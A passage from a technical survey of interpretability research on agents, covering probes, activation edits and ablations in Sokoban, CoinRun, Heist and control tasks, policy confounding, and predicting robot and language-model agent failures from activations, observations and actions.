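Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used both probes and interventions to study an agent that plays Sokoban. In this puzzle, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an eight-by-eight grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. The researchers wanted to know whether the agent plans even though it has no explicit model of the game with which to simulate moves.

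Its network has three recurrent layers, which update three times before each action. Each layer keeps 32 numbers for every square of the grid. The researchers trained linear probes to read two facts about each square from these numbers:

- **approach direction:** the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square
- **push direction:** the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square

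The answer is "never" if the event doesn't happen again in the episode. Both facts depend on what happens later, so the researchers could label a moment only after the episode ended.

The correct answer is "never" for about 80% of squares when predicting approach direction and over 90% when predicting push direction, so a probe could be very accurate by always giving that answer. Bush and colleagues therefore used the macro F1 score, which averages the F1 scores for the five possible answers with equal weight. Each probe's input covered either one square or a three-by-three window.

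| Fact and window | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Observation only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approach direction, one square | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| Approach direction, 3 × 3 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Push direction, one square | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| Push direction, 3 × 3 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.52 |

The activations did much better than the observation, but comparing them on a single square favours the activations. The observation of a square shows only what is there, such as a wall or a box, while the activations for that square can include information from elsewhere on the board, because each layer combines information from neighbouring squares. Widening the window to three by three squares doubled the observation's score, which kept rising more than the activations' score as the window grew to seven by seven.

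The scores therefore show that the network gathers information about a square's future in one place, where a weighted sum can extract it. They don't measure how well a more powerful model could predict the same facts from the whole board. An untrained copy of the network would be a useful control, because its layers would also pass information between squares.

The quantity a probe was trained to predict also made a large difference. Bush and colleagues trained other probes to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead from all the activations of a layer. These were only slightly better than probes that used the observation. They conclude that the agent doesn't plan by listing its next actions in order. The result rules out a list that a linear probe can read, but the network could still hold one in another form.

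When the researchers made the agent wait for five steps at the start of an episode, its network updated 15 times, and the probes also showed the predicted routes becoming more accurate over these updates. In puzzles where a hasty push blocks a corridor, the agent needed to wait longer when the corridor was longer. To solve at least half of these puzzles, it needed no waiting when the corridor was two squares long and three steps of waiting when it was 14 squares long. One would expect this if the network extends its routes a little with each update.

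### Changing the Sokoban agent's route

To test whether the agent uses these predictions, Bush and colleagues changed its activations. A linear probe gives each possible answer k a score by multiplying the activations g by a list of weights w and adding up the results. The researchers added those weights to the activations at chosen squares:

new g = g + wₖ

Adding the probe's weight vector for answer k to the activations at a square always raises the probe's score for k there, by the sum of the squared weights. The probe will therefore tend to output the new answer at an edited square whether or not the agent uses it. The informative evidence is the agent's next actions and the probe's output at squares the researchers did not edit.

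The researchers built 200 levels in which the agent could take a short or a long path to the boxes, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. The agent normally chose the short option. At every step, they added the probe's "never" weights to the activations at squares on the short route. They also added the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route until the agent moved there. An intervention succeeded only if the agent solved the level by the long route. The table compares the probe's weights with random vectors of similar length.

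| Intervention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path, probe weights | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's path, random vectors | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, probe weights | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random vectors | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The probe weights worked much better, although random vectors succeeded surprisingly often. The random vectors' results had standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points, so some of these vectors must have redirected the agent in many levels. Any disturbance that keeps the agent off the short route may be enough to redirect it, because the long route is then the obvious way to solve the level. A success rate of 56% is therefore less impressive than it would have looked without the random vectors as a control.

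Probes with a window of one square scored highest on push directions in layer 2, but intervening on those directions had the greatest effect in layer 3.

The result of a further experiment is harder to explain as a general disturbance. It used 200 levels in which one box stands beside a target at the entrance to a corridor and another box is at the far end. The agent normally pushes the first box onto the target, which blocks the corridor, and it solves none of the levels. The researchers edited only the target square, adding the weights for a later step into the corridor. In layer 2, this edit was highly successful at making the agent push the first box out of the way instead. Although the edit concerned a later move by the agent, it changed an earlier push in a way that made that move possible.

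Editing the box's push direction directly had the opposite pattern. It worked no better than random vectors in layer 2 but much better than the other edit in layer 3. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network detects conflicts between planned moves at layer 2 or between layers 2 and 3, and updates the box routes in layer 3.

The researchers also examined the agent every million steps for the first 50 million of its 250 million training steps. The probe scores rose mostly early in this period. Checkpoints with higher probe scores also solved more additional levels when given five steps to wait. This fits the idea that the predictions are part of a planning process, but many abilities improve together during training, so the correlation is weaker evidence than the interventions. The labels also came from each checkpoint's own behaviour, so some of the rise in scores could reflect behaviour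 that became easier to predict.

### Removing units from control networks

Another way to intervene is to disable part of the network. In *How Do You Act?*, Meyes, Schneider and Meisen (2020) trained one agent for each of three control tasks. In the first, a cart has to swing a hanging pole upright and then balance it. In the second, the agent swings up a pendulum without a cart, and in the third, it only balances a pole. Each policy network has 400 units in its first hidden layer, 300 in its second, and no memory.

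In a UMAP plot of the activations from an episode of the first task, the swing-up formed one path. When the cart reached the end of the rail and reversed, the activations jumped to a second path, which they followed while the agent steadied the pole. During balancing, they alternated between two more paths, which merged when the cart and pole were almost still. The phases of the task were clearly visible in the activations, but they might also have been visible in a UMAP plot of the cart and pole's positions and speeds.

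Meyes and colleagues then removed between 5% and 90% of a layer's units by setting them to zero for a whole episode. They removed a block of neighbouring units each time, moving the block along the layer to test different parts. In the balancing-only task, removing up to half of the first layer usually had no effect. In the swing-up task with a cart, most removals of 5% of the first layer did little harm, but removing units 100 to 119 or 270 to 289 made the agent fail. A few larger removals in the swing-up tasks even raised the return.

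These results show that the damaged networks depended on some groups of units more than others, but not what those units represent. Meyes and colleagues suggest that the first layer handles the swing-up and the second controls the cart, because damage had similar effects in tasks that share each requirement. But they compared three separately trained networks, so the difference could also come from how training happened to distribute functions across each network's layers.

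When the damaged agent failed, its activations left their usual paths. In one episode the pole ended up spinning at high speed, and the activations formed a circle on the map. Meyes and colleagues conclude that the normal pattern is essential for solving the task. But a spinning pole gives the network a cycle of observations, which would produce a circle in many networks. The changed activations may therefore be a result of the failure instead of its cause.

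Researchers could separate these possibilities by feeding the same recorded observations to the intact and damaged networks, as in a comparison of checkpoints. This would also show where the damage first affects a decision. Because setting units to zero directly changes the activation vector, the comparison should focus on later layers or on units that were not zeroed.

The two paths during balancing probably arise because the policy reacts sharply to tiny differences in the pole's angle or speed, pushing the cart one way and then the other. Meyes and colleagues suggested that the same state might produce different activations at different times, but a network without memory can't do this.

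### Editing a feature out of a CoinRun agent

An experiment with the platform game CoinRun tested hidden features by changing weights instead of activations. The agent has to reach a coin while avoiding enemies and buzzsaws. Its network has no memory and receives one small image at a time. To find features that mattered, the researchers measured how much each activation in the third of five image layers contributed to the predicted return. They then combined channels with similar contributions into a few directions and labelled each direction by looking at the image patches that activated it most. Some directions responded to coins, buzzsaws or enemies moving left.

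They tested two of these labels by removing the corresponding direction v from the input of the next layer. The calculation is

new h = h − v × (v · h) / ‖v‖²

If v is (1, 0), for example, the calculation turns the activations (4, 3) into (0, 3). The researchers built this calculation into the weights, so the edited agent could play normally. They ran each version on 10,000 levels, and the table shows the percentage that each version failed, by cause.

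| Version | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Buzzsaw direction removed | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Left-moving enemy direction removed | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original agent, invisible buzzsaws | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Removing the buzzsaw direction made buzzsaws about 34 times as deadly without making the agent worse at anything else. This is strong evidence that the agent uses that direction to avoid buzzsaws. The other edit was slightly less specific because it also increased failures caused by enemies moving right. Enemies can turn around, which may explain some of this increase.

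The last row shows that the agent also had other ways to detect buzzsaws. Making them invisible raised the failure rate by about 32 percentage points, while removing the direction raised it by only 12. If the network stores the same information in more than one place, an intervention can therefore miss some of what the agent uses. When an edit has no effect, the agent may ignore the quantity, or another part of the network may supply it.

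### Redirecting an agent in a maze with several goals

In Heist, another game with generated levels, an agent collects a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, to open locks before it reaches a gem. In the third of one agent's four main image layers, probes identified its current target with 99.3% accuracy. Probes nearer the output were less accurate about the target and more accurate about the direction of movement. This suggests that the network first identifies a goal and then computes how to reach it.

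The probes were only 20% accurate on the first image layer, although several of its individual channels could identify particular objects more than 90% of the time. A probe with access to the whole layer should be able to use those channels. The low accuracy is therefore probably due more to how the researchers fitted or scored the probe than to what the layer contains.

The researchers then placed the three keys and the gem in separate arms of a maze without locks. The agent went to the blue key 93% of the time. The researchers then added the same number to every activation in the fourth image layer, and tried many values for that number. Adding 4.8 sent the agent to the green key 94% of the time, and subtracting 5.8 sent it to the red key 52% of the time. In both cases the agent could usually still find its way through the maze.

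During ordinary episodes, many activations in this layer are strongly negative and rise as the agent collects objects. In one channel, the average rose from −12.6 to −0.8. Adding a constant may therefore imitate a later stage of the game, when the blue key is already gone. This could explain the switch to green, but not why subtracting a number makes the agent look for the red key. The researchers also found the useful values by searching, so the experiment shows that activations can control which target the agent chooses, but not that the agent normally chooses this way.

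In a more targeted experiment, researchers set the activations to zero in three arms of the maze. The agent then went to the remaining arm every time. It still avoided the edited arms however the researchers rearranged the objects. The negative activations therefore seem to mark places worth visiting, not particular objects. Thirteen of the layer's 32 channels were enough to produce this effect.

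### Activations that would never occur naturally

All of these interventions may create activations the network never produces by itself. The agent's reaction would then show how the network handles unusual activations rather than how it normally decides. Bush and colleagues saw signs of this problem. Their interventions worked less well when they multiplied the added weights by a large number, and editing more squares helped when the edits were weak but did harm when they were strong. In Heist, most successful edits at a single location needed values above 99.9% of those in ordinary play.

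A researcher can reduce the problem by using values that the network normally produces. In Heist, for example, zero is an ordinary activation because a region's activations move towards it after the agent has collected the region's contents. In CoinRun, the buzzsaw direction is often inactive because most parts of an image contain no buzzsaw. In a control network, however, zero may be an unusual value for a unit that is normally always active. The virtual rodent experiment avoided this by holding units at their average values, although a combination of ordinary values can still be unusual.

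The way an agent reacts to an edit also helps show whether the edit used the agent's normal mechanism. An agent with badly disrupted activations will often fail, as the damaged control agents did. It is less likely to solve a whole Sokoban level by a specified longer route, or to lose only its ability to avoid buzzsaws. But coherent behaviour doesn't prove that the edit used the normal mechanism, as the red key in Heist shows. The evidence is strongest when researchers make a small edit, predict its effect in advance, compare it with random edits of the same size, and check that the edited vectors lie close to recorded ones.

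### Policy confounding

The result of an intervention can also be correct only on the agent's usual paths. In Suau and colleagues' maze with a green or purple cue, the agents learned to rely on their location instead of the cue. The researchers call the general problem policy confounding. It arises because the agent's own choices link two things that the environment doesn't always connect.

They define it using an operator from causal inference, do, which means setting something by force instead of waiting for it to happen. Let Φ(s) be the part of the state that the agent retains. The policy π confounds this representation if, for some state s and action a,

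expected reward given Φ(s) and a ≠ expected reward given do(Φ(s)) and a

or if the same kind of difference affects what happens next. Suppose Φ(s) is just the agent's location. In its usual episodes, the agent reaches the green goal only after a green cue, so the reward there is always 1. If someone places the agent at the green goal regardless of the cue, the reward is 1 or −1, and its average is 0 if both cues are equally common.

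To find out when the network relied on the cue, Suau and colleagues changed the cue in its input, left the rest of the observation history alone, and measured how much the action probabilities changed at each location. Before training, changing the cue made almost no difference. After 10,000 steps, it made a large difference near the goals. By 100,000 steps, it no longer mattered there, but its effect at the starting point had grown. Someone who tested the trained agent only near the goals would conclude that it ignores the cue, although the cue determines its first move.

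A probe could also mislead by recovering the cue from activations that encode only the agent's location, since the location reveals the cue in normal episodes. The same kind of probe trained on the observed location would predict the cue equally well, which would expose the problem. Testing both probes on episodes where ice has moved the agent to the other path would also help, because its location then no longer matches the cue.

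Policy confounding doesn't require memory. In another maze, the agent can always see its row and column, but its best route stays in the top row. PPO agents learned to ignore the row and did badly when a diversion forced them into the bottom row. DQN agents still did well in all three mazes that Suau and colleagues tested, probably because they store experience from earlier policies. When the researchers reduced this store from 100,000 to 10,000 experiences, DQN agents also developed the bad habit in the coloured maze. Random actions during training helped in only some cases. The mazes were small and purpose-built, and the researchers left open how common the problem is in more realistic tasks.

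A game's rules can create similar ambiguities. In Heist levels with all the locks, the agent always had to collect the blue key first, so ordinary episodes couldn't show whether it was looking for the blue key or for whatever it needed next. These goals no longer coincided in the maze without locks, where the agent's strong preference for the blue key suggests that it had largely learned a fixed order for collecting the keys.

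To find such habits, researchers need to record activations away from the agent's usual paths, for example by starting episodes in unfamiliar places or forcing a few random moves, and then repeat the probes and interventions. They also shouldn't apply the objection to unnatural values too broadly. The trained agent never encounters a purple cue on the path for green in its normal episodes, but the maze allows it. Excluding every combination missing from the log would rule out the tests most likely to reveal what information the agent has stopped using.

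## Do activations predict more than observations and actions in robots and language-model agents?

A practical way to compare the signals is to use each to predict whether an attempt will fail, because the predictions can be scored against the outcome without anyone having to interpret clusters. In 2026, researchers predicted robot failures from activations, and the outcomes of language-model agents from actions and observations. Both often worked well. But these studies did not apply the same method to all three signals from the same agent, so a high score for activations does not show that they predict more than observations or actions.

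### The three signals in larger agents

The robots in these studies mostly use vision-language-action models (VLAs), large networks that turn a camera image and a written instruction into motor commands. VLAs and language models process their input as tokens, small pieces such as a patch of an image or part of a word. Each layer produces one activation vector per token, so a researcher has to either choose which tokens' vectors to record or average the vectors across tokens.

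| Signal | Robot policy | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | camera image and instruction | tool output or a user's reply |
| Hidden activations | a vector for each image patch, word or part of an action | a vector for each piece of text |
| Action vector | motor commands, often for several steps at once | a tool call or a message |

Many language-model agents also write out their reasoning before they act. The network takes this text as input when generating later tokens, so the text works partly like a recurrent state that anyone can read.

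VLAs usually learn by imitating recorded demonstrations, and none of the robot studies describes training the policies it tested with rewards. Imitation teaches a policy which action a demonstrator would take, but doesn't directly train it to estimate whether an attempt is going well. Many reinforcement learning agents do learn such an estimate, so their activations might predict outcomes better than the robots' activations do. Language models usually go through some reinforcement learning after learning to predict text, but the main experiments used ready-made models without training them on the test tasks.

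### Predicting robot failures while recovery is possible

In *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026) recorded 500 attempts by OpenVLA, a VLA with seven billion weights, at ten simulated tasks such as putting two moka pots on a stove. Each attempt ended when the robot succeeded or after 520 steps, and 51.6% succeeded. At each step, they averaged the activations of an early layer over the image tokens and the last 40 steps. They trained a separate logistic regression for each time step to predict whether the attempt would succeed. One version used these dense activations, and another used the 2,048 features of a sparse autoencoder, at most 64 of which were active at once.

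The researchers tested both versions on 95 other attempts and measured the AUROC, as for the capture-the-flag probes. Here, the AUROC is the chance that a failure ranks above a success, and guessing would score 0.5. Over all recorded moments, dense activations scored 0.80 and sparse features 0.81. Scores were about 0.68 in the first 80 steps and 0.75 between steps 240 and 319.

A warning is most useful while the robot can still recover. To estimate when recovery becomes impossible, Rogers and colleagues restored saved moments in the simulator and ran the policy four times from each, with some randomness in its actions. They defined the point of no return as the first tested moment from which all four runs failed, if all runs from every later tested moment failed too. This estimate is rough, because a policy with a 25% chance of success from some moment will still fail all four runs 32% of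 the time.

Before the point of no return, sparse features scored 0.71 and dense activations scored 0.65, but their uncertainty ranges overlapped widely. The table shows how the sparse features performed as an alarm.

| Failure probability needed for an alarm | Successful attempts with a false alarm | Failures caught before the point of no return | Median warning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% | 88% | 190 steps |
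| 0.7 | 25% | 55% | 160 steps |
| 0.9 | 14% | 33% | 70 steps |

The only baseline predicts the more common outcome at each time step. Rogers and colleagues did not test a detector that used only images or motor commands. OpenVLA receives only the current image and the instruction, so by the data-processing inequality its activations can't contain more information about the outcome than those two inputs. The recorded layer is also close to the image.

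Another of their tests suggests that video contains some of the same information as the activations. They used a vision-language model to describe what happens when certain sparse features are active. From only these descriptions and new video clips, a model could partly identify the clips in which the features were active, with an average AUROC of 0.76. With mismatched descriptions, it scored 0.58.

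### Task, elapsed time and number of dimensions

Activations can predict an outcome by revealing which task the robot is doing. OpenVLA succeeded in 12% of attempts at the task with two moka pots and 80% of attempts at putting a book in a caddy. A detector that recognised only the task could get an AUROC of about 0.70 by ranking the 500 attempts by their task's failure rate. This isn't directly comparable with the 0.71 before the point of no return, which covers fewer attempts.

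The same problem affects individual features. For each sparse feature, Rogers and colleagues looked at the 30 attempts in which it was most active. For three of the four features most strongly associated with failure, all 30 were attempts at the moka pot task, and 29 of the 30 failed. But 30 attempts chosen at random from the 50 at that task would include about 26 failures on average, and would include at least 29 about 3% of the time. Among 2,048 features, some are likely to look this predictive by chance.

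The fourth feature is more informative, because its 29 failures came from four tasks. It was highly active when the robot stayed almost still near the object it was supposed to move, which a record of the arm's position would also show.

Elapsed time can also predict failure, because successful attempts end early. Suppose half of all attempts succeed at step 250 and the other half fail at step 520. Predicting failure from the step number alone would then give an AUROC of 0.76 over all recorded moments. The overall scores of 0.80 and 0.81 may partly reflect this effect, since each step has its own regression, which can learn how common failure is at that step. The comparison before the point of no return largely avoids the problem by matching failures and successes at the same time steps.

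Activations also contain many more numbers than actions. Each OpenVLA layer has 4,096 units, while the motor command has seven numbers. With 324 training attempts, a linear classifier with 4,096 inputs could fit almost any set of outcome labels, even random ones. Testing on new attempts exposes this overfitting, but activations still give the classifier more ways to detect the task or the scene.

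Reducing each signal to the same number of dimensions would make the comparison fairer. If the activation detector receives a 40-step average, the action detector should also receive a sequence of commands, and the image detector should be able to use a separately trained image network. Activations from an untrained copy of the policy would be another control, with as many dimensions as those from the trained policy.

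### Named features on three robot policies

*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* compares dense activations with sparse features that have readable names. Its method, MIND, gives a feature a name such as "bowl grasped" or "gripper closing next" if the named fact is true at least 90% of the time the feature is active. MIND then tests the name on new episodes.

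For each named feature, a monitor records whether it is active, how often it was active over the last 4, 16 and 64 frames, and how often it switched on or off. A classifier turns these numbers into a failure score. The alarm goes off after the score stays above a threshold for three frames. The table compares this monitor with a similar one that uses the full activations.

| Policy and tasks | AUROC, dense activations | AUROC, named features |
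|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Spatial tasks | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OpenVLA, Object tasks | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| OpenVLA, Goal tasks | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| π0.5, simulated | 0.988 | 0.991 |
| LingBot-VLA, pressing a bell | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| LingBot-VLA, lifting a pot | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| π0.5, real robot with pot and lid | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| π0.5, real robot with cups | 0.61 | 0.60 |

The uncertainty ranges overlap in every row, so it is unclear whether naming the features helps or harms detection. For both real-robot tasks, the ranges also include chance level. The best of several variants reached 0.84 on the pot-and-lid task, but selecting it after seeing the results biases that figure upward, and the test covered only 19 attempts.

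The OpenVLA tests include new starting positions and, in each set, one task that was new to MIND. Many feature names remained accurate on the new tasks. The failure-detection scores combine the new tasks with familiar ones, so they don't show how well detection transfers to a new task. The simulated π0.5 tests use new arrangements of objects but no new tasks.

MIND mostly detects failures that have already begun. It counts a failure as starting when the robot last dropped the object or when 90% of successful attempts had reached a stage that the failed attempt never reached, whichever came first. In the simulated π0.5 tests, the named-feature alarm came a median of 10 steps after a failure started, compared with 25 for the dense-activation alarm. The named-feature alarm caught 99% of failures and gave false alarms in 3% of successful attempts, compared with 95% and 6% for the dense-activation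 alarm.

On two OpenVLA task sets, 29% to 38% of the dense alarms came before the failure began. The researchers treat these as responses to early differences between episodes, but some could be useful warnings. Comparing attempts at the same task from similar starting positions would help tell the two apart.

Elapsed time also affects these scores. Failed LingBot-VLA attempts run to the step limit, so the researchers scored only the opening frames, where length alone predicts failure no better than chance (AUROC 0.50). LingBot-VLA's scores are lower partly for this reason and partly because 58 of the 91 pot-lifting failures happened after both arms had grasped the pot, too late to appear in those frames. Failed OpenVLA attempts also run to the limit, and roughly 65% of their frames come after the failure began, which makes the failures much easier to identify.

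The researchers compared their monitor with an alarm based only on length, which went off once an attempt had lasted longer than 95% of successful ones. The length-based alarm went off 49 to 158 steps after the failure began, compared with 10 to 28 steps for the monitor's named features. The researchers did not include a failure detector that uses only images or only motor commands.

Probing an untrained network gives some idea of how much the policy's inputs reveal. On the real robot, probes for facts such as whether the hand held the lid had a median AUROC of 0.998 on the main part of the trained π0.5 network and 0.87 on an untrained copy, which still received the images and joint readings. Activations near the output are also less distinct from actions. In the part of π0.5 that generates motor commands, 57% to 59% of the variation in the final-stage activations copied the commands.

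Named features could still help explain failures. If a gripper closes short of a bowl, video may not show whether the policy misjudged the bowl's position or started to close the gripper too early. MIND can show that "gripper closing next" was active while "gripper near bowl" was not. But a language model that used such records correctly identified the type of failure in only 15 of 48 OpenVLA cases, about as often as a simple rule.

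A feature's name also doesn't reliably show what the feature does. Forcing one named feature to stay active moved OpenVLA's arm in the named direction for 12 of 14 movements, but in π0.5, a feature that accurately predicted movement in one direction pushed the arm the opposite way.

### Behaviour and internal features side by side

In *Beyond Task Success*, Mai, Zhu and Do (2026) compared seven robot policies by their behaviour and their sparse features. Three are VLAs that output actions directly, and four are world-action models, which also learn to predict future images or states. The researchers measured how smoothly each robot moved, how far it brought the target towards its goal and how much it disturbed other objects. They also classified sparse features as memorised (specific to a few episodes), reactive (related to the current situation) or predictive (related to what happens next).

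| Policy | Type | Success | Movement of other objects | Predictive features, by part of the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos Policy | world-action | 98.0% | 0.017 | 2.0–5.9% |
| VLA-JEPA | world-action | 97.1% | 0.036 | 13.2–59.8% |
| LingBot-VA | world-action | 98.0% | 0.174 | 4.3–53.2% |
| FastWAM | world-action | 95.3% | 0.673 | 2.0–7.3% |
| π0.5 | VLA | 96.6% | 0.687 | 0.8–1.2% |
| X-VLA | VLA | 95.8% | 0.736 | 0.3–0.9% |
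| π0 | VLA | 66.9% | 0.814 | 0.5–0.8% |

Six policies have success rates between 95% and 98% but differ by a factor of more than 40 in how much they disturb other objects. The world-action models disturb them less and have more predictive features. Mai and colleagues suggest that these features help explain the cleaner behaviour, but acknowledge that the evidence shows only an association.

The association is weak even within the world-action models. Cosmos Policy and FastWAM have similar shares of predictive features, but FastWAM moved other objects about 40 times as far. LingBot-VA ran on only one of the four task sets, so its figures aren't fully comparable with the other models'.

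The study suggests a simple action-based baseline for detecting failures. On a harder set of two-armed tasks, π0.5 failed in 55.7% of attempts, and its motor commands barely changed in about 95% of those failures (53.0% of all attempts). If successful attempts involve more movement, a detector that measured only changes in the commands might catch most of these failures. But a motionless robot also scores well for smoothness, so a single measure of action quality can rate inactivity as good control.

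### Predicting outcomes from a language-model agent's log

*Divergent Paths* tests actions and observations separately and together. DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking and GPT-5-mini attempted customer-service tasks (Tau2-Bench), function-calling tasks (BFCLv3) and simulated medical consultations (AgentClinic). Each model made 50 attempts per task, and the researchers kept only tasks with both successes and failures. They compared attempts within each task, so recognising the task could not help predict the outcome.

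A separate text encoder turned each action and observation into a vector of 3,072 numbers. One representation averages these vectors over the whole attempt, and another uses the sequences of cluster codes described earlier. The table gives the AUROC averaged over the three models. These averages use the best classifier for each combination of model and signal, so they are slightly optimistic.

| Representation and tasks | Actions | Observations | Both |
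|---|---|---|---|
| Average, Tau2-Bench | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Average, BFCLv3 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Average, AgentClinic | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Clusters, Tau2-Bench | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Clusters, BFCLv3 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Clusters, AgentClinic | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Observations or actions alone work almost as well as both together, probably because a tool's output reveals much about the request, and the next request often depends on that output. Which of the two does better alone depends on the method. On Tau2-Bench, actions do better with averaged vectors, and observations do better with clustered steps.

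The researchers tested reasoning text on Tau2-Bench for the one model that exposed it. Averaged reasoning vectors alone scored 0.886, actions and observations scored 0.910, and all three together scored 0.906. When they used clusters, adding the reasoning lowered the score from 0.916 to 0.852, so a longer vector can make prediction worse. Reasoning text isn't the same as hidden activations, which might contain information that never appears in the text.

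The study also trains a network, Precog-RM, to place successful and failed attempts at the same task far apart. For a new task, it averages the vectors of a few known successes and a few known failures, then compares a new attempt with the two averages:

probability of success = exp(−distance to successes) / [exp(−distance to successes) + exp(−distance to failures)]

If the distances are 1 and 2, the predicted probability of success is 0.73. With about 33 labelled attempts per new task, Precog-RM scored between 0.78 and 0.95, and beat the simpler methods in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark. It did not transfer to new kinds of task. After training on Tau2-Bench and BFCLv3, it scored 0.62 on AgentClinic, while the same network with random weights scored 0.68.

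These scores use nearly complete attempts. A version trained on unfinished attempts could stop an attempt early once it was at least 90% confident in its prediction. It stopped 45% of Tau2-Bench attempts and predicted 84% of those correctly. For BFCLv3, it stopped 37% and was right about 90% of the time, while its predictions for AgentClinic were close to chance. The study has no baseline that uses only the number of steps. Averaging removes the step count, but repeated failed requests in a long attempt could still change the average.

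AgentClinic outcomes are hard to predict partly because the model's final diagnosis varies by chance. The researchers removed the final diagnosis from each consultation's history and had the model generate it again ten times. Depending on the model, 17% to 34% of the histories led to a substantial mix of right and wrong diagnoses. Even a predictor that gave the exact probability of a correct diagnosis for each history would reach an AUROC of only 0.89 to 0.95. A predictor using activations computed before the final diagnosis could not exceed this limit, because the same model computes the same activations from the same history.

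The study's one reinforcement learning experiment used Precog-RM to stop attempts early while training another model, Qwen3-8B. One setting saved 47.3% of the computation, and the trained model succeeded in 31.9% of test attempts, compared with 35.0% after normal training and 20.8% before training. This shows that the predictions can be useful during reinforcement learning, but the experiment didn't compare the trained agent's activations with its observations and actions.

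### Activations when a preferred action changes

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* studies gpt-oss-20b in a small grid world, where it has to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. The observation is clearly a better signal of the agent's position than the activations are. Every prompt contains the whole grid as text, including the agent's position, so a simple program could read the position without error. In states left out of the probe's training data, a probe on the model's activations found the exact cell in only 34.8% of cases before the model began reasoning, and in 13.1% afterwards.

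The model's actions nevertheless became more consistent with the beliefs that the probes decoded. The "belief-action gap" measures how much lower the chosen action's value is than that of the best action, given the decoded belief about the state. The values come from a separate model fitted to the agent's choices. The average gap fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after it, so the actions could fit the decoded beliefs better without the position becoming easier to decode.

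The researchers interrupted the model's reasoning at many points and forced it to choose an action, so that they could follow each decision as it formed. The preferred action changed six times on average before it settled, typically about halfway through the text. One of the clusters of reasoning sentences described earlier contained 14.0% of the sentences at which the preference settled, but only 5.9% of sentences at similar positions in the same decisions. Matching the positions matters because the model tends to read the grid first and work out a solution later, so some clusters become more common later in the text regardless of when the preference settles.

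Several clusters were also more common when the model's preferred action changed. The same clusters appeared whether the model switched from a best action to a worse one or from a worse action to a best one, so they indicate changes in the preferred action more than errors. An alarm based on them would go off for corrections as well as mistakes.

The model's answers to six questions about the grid suggest that most changes in its preferred action did not come from a change in how it understood the situation. Across 682 changes of preferred action, an answer went from correct to incorrect or the reverse only 14 times. In 66 of the 161 changes from a best action to a worse one, all six answers remained correct.

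The activations contained information beyond elapsed time. A small network used the activations of the last 12 or fewer tokens to predict how strongly the model favoured one action, with a rank correlation of 0.771. A baseline using the length of the reasoning reached 0.644, and one using the position in the text reached 0.371. Much of the activation score could therefore come from length.

Changing these activations had little effect on the chosen action, much less than changing the reasoning text did. Adding a direction associated with a particular action produced that action in 3.6% of cases, the same as adding a random direction. Adding a sentence that recommended the model's second choice always switched the forced action when the probability of the model's eventual action was below 0.7.

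The grid world would also suit a direct comparison of signals, because the prompts, activations and forced actions all come from the same moments. The researchers already tried to predict whether a currently best choice would become worse within the next three sentences. A baseline built from behaviour had an average precision of 0.273, and adding the model's answers about the grid raised it to 0.334. Running the same test separately on the prompt, the forced-action probabilities and the activations, each reduced to the same number of dimensions, would show which signal best predicts these mistakes.
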